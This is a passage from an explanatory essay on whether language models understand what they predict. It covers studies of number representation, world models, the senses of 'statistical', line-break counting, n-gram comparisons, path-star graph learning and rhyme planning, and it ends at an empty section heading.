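Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at two of the same models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and at Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number by its place on four circles and a straight line, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then add by rotation, much as the small networks did in modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

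| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 (or 195) |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly blurred reading gives the approximate size of the answer but not its last digit. On the circle that repeats every 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the last digit is clear but the tens are unknown. Together, the two readings give 95, which is still the nearest number ending in 5 even if the approximate reading is off by 4 in either direction. The straight line, which represents overall size, rules out 195.

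At school, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens column. The method in the table needs no carrying, because the approximate reading gives the tens. The table shows how the representation can determine the sum, but a model may weight the circles differently when it produces an answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity for that number with the values the helix formula predicts for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's real activity for the right number. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

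The two studies may be describing the same mechanism at different levels. A unit that responds when the answer ends in 5 could be taking its input from one of the circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix can describe the activity of individual units. Nikankin and colleagues consider circular features only part of the mechanism, because the models also use other features and rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves found that the helix doesn't fully describe how the models do some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Switching off units can't settle the disagreement. Even if the model adds by rotation, many units could use the result, each for certain answers, and switching off the units for answers ending in 5 would then hurt exactly those sums.

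On either account, the models use some of the structure of numbers, which a table of memorised sums would not. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, and GPT-J 80.5%. But both studies used only numbers that the models read as single tokens, so they don't show whether the models' method works for numbers of any length, as the school method does.

### Carrying knowledge over to new tasks

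Fine-tuning can test whether a network trained only to continue lists of Othello moves can use what it learned for another task. In the 2024 study, an Othello network trained on random games did well on both parts of the test used for the taxi routes. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a similar network on 100 examples. They then checked whether the network gave the same label to move orders that led to the same board. It scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than a network that started from random weights (0.71). A network can therefore treat a board consistently when predicting moves and still fail to do so in a new task.

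Training on moves did, however, help the transformer tell which player had more discs, raising its accuracy from 75% to 96%. The researchers also fine-tuned networks of another design to output the whole board. Even when the board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks seemed to have kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

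*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its simplified analysis of training, the next-token loss pulls the representations of two histories together mainly when the same token comes next. If two taxi routes meet at a corner and then leave it in different directions, the loss does little directly to make the network represent the corner as one place.

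The most direct recent evidence comes from Detkov and Thomson's *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (September 2026). They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right must lead from 1 to 2. They withheld from training 5% of the moves, all of which could be inferred from the rest.

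A transformer that saw every state along each path learned all the training moves but got fewer than 1% of the missing ones right. A wider network, a larger world or longer training did not help. The researchers then trained a network on the same paths but hid the intermediate states from its input, so it had to work out where two actions in a row would lead. It got at least 93% of the missing moves right. But even with the states hidden, no network learned that repeating an action three times leads back to the starting state.

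Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect when they fine-tuned language models on family relationships. They trained some models on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The first group was right about 1% of the time, and the second 73%, when asked for a grandparent that the training text had never named as one. The second phrasing comes close to stating the answer. When the researchers removed such hints in an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% but was still 50%.

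Both groups of language models learned by next-token prediction, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. The wording of the training sentences determined how much each model had to infer. Ordinary text contains both kinds of sentence, and these experiments don't show what a model learns from the mixture. Even with the better method, a network trained on two-action paths in another artificial world recovered 95% of the missing moves that followed directly from its training data, but only 49% of those that required one further inference.

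### A partial model or none

A defender of language models can reply that people also rely on partial models and local rules, so if understanding required a complete and consistent model, hardly anyone would understand anything. A taxi driver may know the usual routes but get lost when a bridge closes. Most people who can catch a ball couldn't state the law of gravity, and many would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1.

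The reply is right that an incoherent map of Manhattan doesn't prove a complete lack of understanding. But the reply doesn't show that a given network has even a partial model. The program that gives every Connect 4 column the same probability has no model of the game, even a partial one, yet its moves are nearly always legal.

A partial model should be right and wrong about the same things however we test it. Suppose a driver wrongly believes a certain street runs to the river. The mistake should show up in her directions, her distance estimates and her choice of detours. If a network's mistakes about the street depend on the route it took to get there or on the question we ask, it probably has no consistent representation of the street.

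Researchers could look for such recurring mistakes, then change the network's representation of the street and see whether its answers to all these questions change together. They could also test whether the network learns a new task about the same streets faster than a network with random weights does.

We can already tell some of these cases apart from existing results. The random-walk network has a partial model of Manhattan, since it distinguishes corners almost perfectly and handles most detours. The orbit network has shown no stable model of force, right or wrong. The networks that saw every state in Detkov and Thomson's left-right world learned thousands of separate facts, but apparently not the rule that connects them.

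## What "statistical" says about a language model

A network that adds with many narrow rules, or predicts orbits without any stable law of force, may seem to confirm that language models are "just statistics". People use "statistical" in at least four senses, and whether the label is a criticism depends on which one they mean.

### Four senses of the word

A model can be statistical in the sense that it was fitted to data. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig defines a statistical model as a mathematical model modified or trained using data points, and adds that such models are often, but not always, probabilistic. For example, a straight line fitted to people's heights and weights is a statistical model that gives one weight for each height and no probabilities.

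"Statistical" can also mean that a model outputs a probability distribution, or that it works by looking up how often words occur together. A model that worked by lookup would continue "strong" with "coffee" because "strong coffee" is common in its training text.

People sometimes use "statistical" to mean that a model captures correlation but not causation. Storms often follow a fall in the barometer. A model that captured only this correlation could predict storms from barometer readings, but not whether pushing the needle down by hand would cause one.

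Every language model is fitted to data and outputs probabilities. We can't infer from either fact how the network computes those probabilities from the text. The claims that a model looks up frequencies or has learned nothing about causes are separate, and each could be true of one model and false of another.

Training on text alone doesn't prove the claim about causes, because people write about what they did and what happened as a result, including what happens when somebody taps a barometer. Some causes can't be recovered from text, but that doesn't stop a model from learning others. Successful interventions on a network don't disprove the claim either, because they show what causes the network's output. A network can use a representation of the board to choose its moves without representing what causes what in the world. A better test would be to ask a model about the effects of actions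 that its training text doesn't describe.

### A table of word pairs, a Kalman filter and a person

Suppose "strong" occurs 100 times in a collection of text: 50 times before "coffee", 30 times before "tea" and 20 times before "wind". A program that stores these counts will choose "coffee" after "strong" with a probability of 0.5. It is statistical in all four senses. Early language models were often tables of this kind, which may be partly why people treat the four senses as one.

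The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from imprecise measurements, is a different case. Suppose a train is at 100 metres along a track and moving at 20 metres per second. The filter predicts that it will be at 120 metres a second later. A radar then puts it at 126 metres. The filter combines the two figures:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{prediction}+K(\text{measurement}-\text{prediction}),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

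P is the variance of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty, and R is the variance of the measurement. If P is 4 and R is 12, then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 121.5 metres. The estimate is closer to the prediction than to the measurement because the radar is less reliable. The variance of the estimate is 3, so it is a little less uncertain than the prediction was.

The filter's output is a probability distribution centred on 121.5 metres, and engineers often set its variances from data. But the filter contains a model of motion rather than looking up how often trains have been at 121.5 metres. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, an engineer can add the effect of the brakes to the prediction, which falls from 120 to 119 metres. The filter can then predict the result of braking without any record of a train that braked. This shows that a statistical system can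 contain a model of what it predicts. It doesn't show that training would find the equations of motion, because engineers write them into the filter by hand.

We can also describe a person statistically. Shannon estimated about one bit of information per character for English text that people wrote. A person's next word has some probability given what she has said so far, and she learned her vocabulary from examples. It doesn't follow that she chooses words by their frequency, or that she can't tell causes from correlations.

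| | Fitted to data | Probabilities | Looks up frequencies | Only correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of word pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kalman filter with brakes | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Human speaker | In part | As a description of her text | No | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Needs testing | Needs testing |

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which we can explain any system that processes information, and Kelly uses them to analyse language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the procedures that operate on them. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those procedures, such as neurons or silicon chips.

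A description of a system at one level doesn't determine its description at the others. The Clock and Pizza networks share a computational description because they solve the same problem, addition on a clock. They use different algorithms, since the Clock network adds angles and the Pizza network finds midpoints. Either algorithm could run on several kinds of chip.

The four senses of "statistical" relate differently to Marr's levels. One is that developers fitted the model to data, which is a fact about its history and belongs to none of the levels. Another is that its output is a probability distribution, which is a computational fact. A third is that it looks up frequencies, which is a procedure and so belongs to the algorithmic level. The fourth is a claim about correlation and causation. It is computational if it means that the model gives wrong answers about the effects of actions,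 and algorithmic if it means that the model has no representation of causes.

The fact that a language model gives probabilities does not show that it only looks up which words go together. The fact is computational, about what the model computes, while the claim is algorithmic, about how the model computes it. Calling the model "statistical" to get from one to the other is a version of the redescription fallacy, because only that word connects them.

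### Where next-token prediction belongs

Kelly puts next-token prediction at the computational level. In his view, calling a language model a pattern-matching engine describes its task fairly accurately but gives almost no information about its algorithm. He compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river branches where it does.

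Kelly thinks researchers have described the algorithmic level only in fragments. One of his examples is a mechanism that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives some milk to someone, the model has to continue with "Mary". The researchers identified 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and sorted them into seven groups by function. Some identify the subject, others suppress wrong names and others pass the right name to the output. Together they carry out a procedure that the model can reuse on other sentences, rather than looking up stored ones.

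Lin, by contrast, writes that language models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level". Lin seems to mean only that each run of the network produces a distribution over the next token. In Marr's terms, this describes the network's output, although the word "mechanistic" suggests a claim about its algorithm. Lin's main concern is that people confuse the training objective with the trained model, which is a different mistake from confusing Marr's levels.

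In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander uses levels of optimisation, as in his comparison with evolution, instead of Marr's levels of description. He places next-token prediction at the level of the process that shaped the network. He argues that people are predictors at that level too, and that neither people nor AI systems are merely predictors at the levels below.

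The three writers disagree partly because "next-token prediction" can refer to a way of training, a task or a kind of output. Kelly's placement is the most useful for the question of understanding because it leaves the mechanism open. But "predicts the next token" is a very general computational description that applies equally to naming a murderer and closing a bracket. For a particular prediction, we can often describe the network's problem more precisely and then look for the procedure that solves it.

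### Counting characters to the end of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this for line breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the Anthropic research that Alexander discusses. Old emails, scanned articles and computer code often have lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit on the line.

In one of the study's examples, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the next token should be a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. The model therefore needs some chemistry as well as an estimate of length. It receives only tokens, without character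 counts or a stated line width.

The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model placed line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

The model starts by estimating how many characters are on the current line. Several attention heads in the earliest layers multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average length of a token, and adjust the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The next layer refines this estimate. The model records it as a position on a curve, using ten overlapping patterns of activity. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so their relative strengths give the position more precisely than either alone.

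Other heads compare the estimate with the width of earlier lines. They rotate one curve against the other so that the two match when the current line is slightly shorter than the limit. This works for any width. A single head's response doesn't always show how much space is left. One head, for example, responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Together, several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity.

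Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next. It represents these two quantities in separate directions, so a straight boundary can divide the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't in 91% of comparisons.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another count, the model changed its line-break prediction to match. When they deleted the information about the count, the loss rose sharply on line breaks but hardly at all on other tokens.

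A table of word frequencies doesn't describe this procedure, because the words alone don't determine whether a line break should follow. The words "also called" may come 42 characters into a line in one document and 12 in another. A table of whole lines would need a separate entry for each line width and, like Block's lookup table, would be far too large to store.

The model's procedure does use statistics from its training text, such as the average length of a token. An association can also cause it to make mistakes. In files that record changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had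 only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators.

Haiku has had post-training, so this isn't a pure test of next-token prediction, but Gurnee and colleagues note that line breaks are common in pretraining text and that even tiny models can learn to predict them. The study doesn't explain some parts of the procedure, including how the model arrives at one width when earlier lines differ. It also concerns text layout, so it provides little evidence about whether the model understands aluminium.

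### The sceptic's hypothesis about frequencies

A sceptic can accept all of this and say that line breaks are a special case. On this view, "statistical" is a hypothesis about mechanism, namely that for most tokens a language model relies on how often short sequences of words occurred in its training data. If so, models should do better on common sequences than on rare ones, and GPT-4's trouble with ciphers that decode to unlikely sentences is some evidence for the hypothesis.

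Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with rules based on how often n-grams, or sequences of n tokens, appear in the training data. A rule looks at up to seven of the preceding tokens and either keeps each one, drops it or accepts any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule finds what followed exactly those words in the training data, and another finds what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". Each of the several hundred rules gives its own probabilities for the next token.

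Nguyen trained one transformer on simple children's stories and a larger one on Wikipedia. For each prediction on new text, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule matched the transformer's top prediction 79% of the time for the stories and 68% for Wikipedia. In one story, the transformer's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play", as was that of a rule based on other sentences with "loved to" in the same position, though the actual next word was "climb".

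These figures are high, but Nguyen chose each rule after seeing what the transformer predicted. With enough rules, this could succeed trivially. For example, if every token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, some rule would match every time. Nguyen therefore also compared the full probability distributions. Turning the best rule's distribution into the transformer's would require moving an average of 27% of the probability between tokens for the stories, and 39% for Wikipedia. His rules do better than the trivial ones would, but they leave a good deal of the transformer's distribution unmatched.

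A fairer test of the hypothesis uses a rule fixed in advance. Nguyen tried one that finds the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that also occurs in the training data, and predicts from how often each token followed that run. It agreed with the transformer's top prediction 57% of the time for the stories and 44% for Wikipedia. So frequencies of short sequences can reproduce about half of these transformers' top predictions. To explain the rest of the matches, we would need to know how the transformer "selects" among hundreds of rules, if it uses them at all. Nguyen says that his rules describe the predictions but don't explain them.

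A transformer's predictions can match those of a table of word frequencies without the transformer looking anything up. A model that tracked the subject of a sentence would continue "The keys" with "are", and so would the table, because the people who wrote the text followed the same grammar. Cases where the two methods disagree are more informative. After "The keys to the cabinet", a table that keeps only the last two words would probably favour "is", although the subject is still "keys".

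Nguyen's results during training also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The transformer's predictions at first moved closer to all the rules, but later moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer while continuing to approach those that use six or seven. He thinks the best current models clearly go well beyond rules of this kind, since a model can't write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request by matching short strings.

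He suggests that such models might instead apply statistical rules to categories of words or ideas. This would make the hypothesis more plausible but less sceptical. If the categories can include "the subject is plural" or "eight characters are left on this line", then a model that uses statistics over them is representing the structure of its text. Anyone who offers the hypothesis as an alternative to understanding therefore has to say which categories the model lacks.

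### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's answer

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known case against statistical models of language. In 1957 he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, whereas "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" isn't grammatical. Nobody had any reason to use either sentence, so a statistical model might score them as equally remote from English. He concluded that being grammatical is different from being frequent.

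The conclusion is right, and the objection works against a table that assigns zero probability to every sequence it hasn't recorded, but not against every model fitted to data. A model that had learned to group words by kind could detect that two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb often occur in that order, even if these five words never appeared together in its training data. Millière and Buckner report a large body of evidence that modern language models are sensitive to abstract grammatical structure. Researchers have also found mechanisms inside these models for subject-verb agreement and for questions such as "What did Mary buy?", where "what" stands for the thing bought.

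Millière and Buckner think these findings challenge the claim that grammar can't, even in principle, be learned from data. The findings don't refute Chomsky's separate argument that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because language models learn from vastly more words than any child hears.

Chomsky raised a different objection at a symposium at MIT in 2011. He complained that researchers now call a model successful if it approximates "unanalyzed data", which he considered a new notion of success in the history of science. According to a transcript on the linguistics blog Language Log, he compared this to studying bee communication by filming swarms instead of doing the complex experiments that bee scientists do. With enough film, he argued, someone could predict the next swarm quite well but learn nothing about how bees communicate.

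Norvig agrees that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but he argues that it shows "something is working right" and so is evidence, though not proof, that a model is scientifically successful too. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011), he also argues that statistical reasoning can be more sophisticated than looking at the previous one or two words, and that a simple model may be unable to describe what nature does.

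This reply does not refute Chomsky's point about explanation, since a network that predicts English perfectly would not by itself tell linguists how people produce it. But "unanalyzed" describes only what the researchers have done with the data. A network could find the structure of a language without its developers knowing that structure. Slides from the MIT Media Lab (2015) summarise another complaint Norvig considers, that a statistical model may simulate something accurately but do it "completely the wrong way". Predictive accuracy can neither prove nor refute this complaint, because it is about the algorithm.

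Gurnee and colleagues worked more like the bee scientists. As well as recording where Haiku broke its lines, they changed its internal estimate of length and checked whether the breaks moved as they expected.

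## Difficulties that come from predicting one token at a time

Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks depend on the word that would otherwise come next, so the model takes into account text slightly beyond the next token. Some critics still think that predicting one token at a time is the wrong way to learn anything that needs planning. People often decide how a sentence will end before they begin it, but a language model has to output the beginning first.

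### The chain rule

The order of output doesn't rule out any kind of text. By the chain rule of probability, we can write the probability of any sequence of tokens as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that 70% of writers would continue with "an accountant" and 30% with "a bookkeeper", and that each writer picks the job first and then the article that suits it. A next-token predictor has to output the article first, but if it gives "an" a probability of 0.7 and then gives "accountant" a probability of 1, the phrase has a probability of 0.7, as it does among the writers. To get the article right, though, the predictor needs information about a word it hasn't yet produced.

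So if next-token prediction has a limit, it must be because either a network can't do enough computation to find the right probabilities or training doesn't lead it to them.

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token is to predict. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The fixed amount of computation does impose a limit. After "The smallest prime factor of" and a 500-digit number, there is a correct next token, but a network may be unable to find it in one pass. This limit comes from the architecture, not the objective, as do other bounds on what transformers can compute. It also applies to each token rather than to the whole text. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them in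 later computations, and theoretical work has shown that this increases what transformers can compute.

### Do errors compound?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that small errors accumulate as a model writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set out a simple version of this argument. If a model has a probability e of getting each token wrong, and there is only one right answer of n tokens, then

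$$p(\text{whole answer right})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 100-token answer is entirely right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance falls to about 13% for 200 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the error rate being the same everywhere. In practice, errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets 57% of its 100-token answers right, not 37%. The result is also very sensitive to e. If e were 0.01%, 99% of 100-token answers would be right.

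The formula also assumes that a model can't recover from any departure from the one right answer, although most questions have many acceptable answers and a model can notice a mistake, say so and try again. Developers can also add a separate program that checks each step and goes back when it finds an error. Self-correction isn't guaranteed, because teacher forcing never trains a model to continue from its own mistakes, but the training text does contain examples of people correcting theirs.

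Bachmann and Nagarajan object mainly to the argument's assumption that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. A network that is right 99% of the time at each step may have learned the task well but carry it out unreliably. They think a more serious problem is that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor for some tasks.

### A graph that is easy to solve backwards

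Their example is a puzzle they call a path-star graph. Several paths lead outwards from a central starting point, and the network has to find the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8 and the two paths are 7–3–9–4 and 7–5–1–8. The network receives the connections in random order:

9→4, 5→1, 7→3, 1→8, 7→5, 3→9

It must answer 7, 5, 1, 8. The easiest method is to work backwards. Only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and 7 leads to 5. Under teacher forcing, however, the network gets the answer so far, which makes most of the puzzle trivial:

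| Answer so far | Next number | How the network can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Work backwards from 8 to 1, then to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the connection that starts with 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the connection that starts with 1 |

Only the first choice, between 3 and 5, requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut for the other numbers a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

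Once the network has learned the shortcut, it can learn to work backwards only from the first choice, where it gets no credit for partial progress. If the full method has four steps and the network could do ten different things at each, there are 10,000 combinations, and getting three steps right may be no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

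The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In most cases the networks learned to answer the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size and shape they did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This shows that the networks had learned the shortcut.

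The researchers then changed the training in two ways. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the answer so far with identical placeholder tokens, so that the network had to predict every number from the list of connections alone. In reversed training, they kept ordinary next-token prediction but had the network write the answer backwards, as 8, 1, 5, 7. For GPT-2 Large, the percentages of correct answers were:

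| Graph (path length includes the start) | Random choice | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training removes the shortcut, so the network can again use the later numbers to learn to work backwards. The number just before the goal is only one step away, and each number the network masters makes the one before it easier to learn. In one of these graphs, GPT-2 Large did learn the later numbers first. But networks are hard to train this way. GPT-2 Large failed completely on the largest graphs, and the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest.

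Training on the reversed path makes every step a simple lookup, because only one number leads to each number on the path. Its success shows that the architecture can represent the solution and that next-token training can find it. The chain rule applies equally well in both directions, but the reversed order is far easier to learn. Token order also matters when models learn facts in one direction and have trouble reversing them.

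Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they didn't test very large models and that it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure.

### Small changes that make the puzzle learnable

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the failure is weak evidence about next-token prediction in general, because minor changes to the puzzle remove it. Frydenlund trained small transformers from scratch and confirmed that they failed even on graphs of nine numbers. But they could learn small graphs after any of several changes, most of which kept the ordinary next-token objective.

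One change was to hide some of the answer so far during training, which blocks the shortcut. Another left the shortcut available, but the question sometimes named a number partway along the path instead of the last one. In the example above, if the question names 1 instead of 8, the network has to work back only one step, from 1 to 5. Once it learns that, it can learn to work back two. Training on paths of different lengths also helped. Frydenlund concludes that the original puzzle is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself, and that blocking the shortcut isn't essential.

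This refutes the claim that next-token training cannot solve the puzzle, but it doesn't show that such training solves it efficiently. Every method stopped working as the graphs grew, and no experiment used more than five paths. With the original study's settings, naming different numbers along the path worked in only 3 of 20 attempts. Frydenlund mentions similar problems of scale in work on more general graphs and suspects that searching graphs may be hard for reasons that don't apply to natural text.

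### Making up something new

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks at tasks that, unlike the puzzle, have many right answers, such as inventing a joke. Its example is "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever made up the joke probably started from it, because "sneakers" connects shoes with spies.

In a simplified version, the network learns from sequences that name two children and then their parent, and has to produce new sequences of the same kind. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But under teacher forcing the network receives both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. It then has to learn to predict the second child from the first, which means learning which children are siblings. If there are 100 parents with ten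 children each, the efficient method requires learning 1,000 facts about which child belongs to which parent, while the other method requires learning roughly 9,000 pairings.

Nagarajan and colleagues scored each network by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Adding teacherless training to the ordinary objective raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's score nearly fivefold on this task and on one that involved finding triangles in a graph. The model trained only on next tokens failed mostly by repeating its training data. Reversing the sequence can't help with triangles, because the three corners have no natural order.

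Unlike the path-star result, this is a difference in efficiency. The next-token model did learn something, and the researchers expect its disadvantage to shrink as the amount of data grows. Smaller transformers gained little or nothing from teacherless training. In news summarisation, larger GPT-2 models trained this way produced slightly more varied summaries, but not consistently. These experiments therefore don't settle whether training on several tokens at once helps large models in general.

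### A rhyme before the line

If next-token training discouraged planning in every task, large language models should write each line of a rhyming poem without planning its ending, and choose a rhyming word only when they reach it. Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that Claude did something like this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested the guess by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

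At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit". The pattern for "rabbit" also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, they added the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It often changed the rest of the line to fit. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

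Lindsey and colleagues found patterns for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the patterns. The model had also been post-trained, so the result doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produced the planning.

Maar and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because they tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They calculated the average difference in activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

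To check whether the models prepared for their rhymes, the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the same model to fill in that word. In every model, the new word rhymed with the missing first line more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the second line had been leading towards the rhyme. The effect was generally weaker in small models and base models, but since base models showed it too, next-token training can produce some planning by itself.

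It is less clear how far ahead the models plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the larger models of three families. When they replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, almost never did. Those other models still relied on the last word of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

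These results are compatible with Maar's. A model can steer a line towards "-ight" by repeatedly referring back to the word it has to rhyme with, without having chosen "light" at the line break. But Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if a representation of a specific future word causes the model to produce both that word and a suitable context for it. Their models met this requirement over very short distances. In the accountant example, the 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" before choosing "an", and suppressing that representation made "an" less likely.

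### Why planning can succeed in poems and fail on graphs

Although the loss scores one token at a time, a transformer can use activations from earlier positions when it predicts later tokens. In a poem, training therefore adjusts the activations at a line break partly to improve predictions many words later. A network can learn to store a rhyme there if doing so helps it predict the end of the next line.

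On the path-star graph, storing the path wouldn't help the network predict the later numbers, because it can look up each one from the number before it. In a couplet, the correct preceding words help much less in predicting the next one. After "His hunger was like a starving", a network that didn't use the rhyme might well favour "dog" or "wolf". To predict "rabbit", it still needs to use the rhyme with "grab it".

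Looking ahead in ordinary text can also reduce the loss immediately, and in small steps. Suppose that "an" follows prompts like the one about financial records 20% of the time. A network that ignores the job gives "an" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 2.3 bits when "an" is correct. A network that partly identifies the job might give it 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit, and one that predicts "accountant" might give it 0.9, for a loss of only 0.15 bits. Each improvement lowers the loss, whereas on the graph a half-learned method is no better than a guess. Text also contains many easy versions of the same problem, which Frydenlund had to add to the puzzle. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly.

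Next-token training might still be an inefficient way to teach a model to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. The author had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal. A network that is given the betrayal and the friend's confession can easily predict the explanation, so it may learn little about how to set it up in advance. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that such a network would write arbitrary twists and then invent contrived reasons for them. One way to test this would be to train two networks on the same stories, giving only one a summary of each ending before the story begins, and compare how well they set up their twists.

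## What happens when the pretraining objective is changed

Networks that failed on the path-star graph with ordinary training succeeded once researchers reversed the answer or hid part of it. Language models might also understand more in general if developers replaced next-token prediction with another objective. To test this, researchers have to change the objective while keeping everything else the same.

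### What a fair comparison needs

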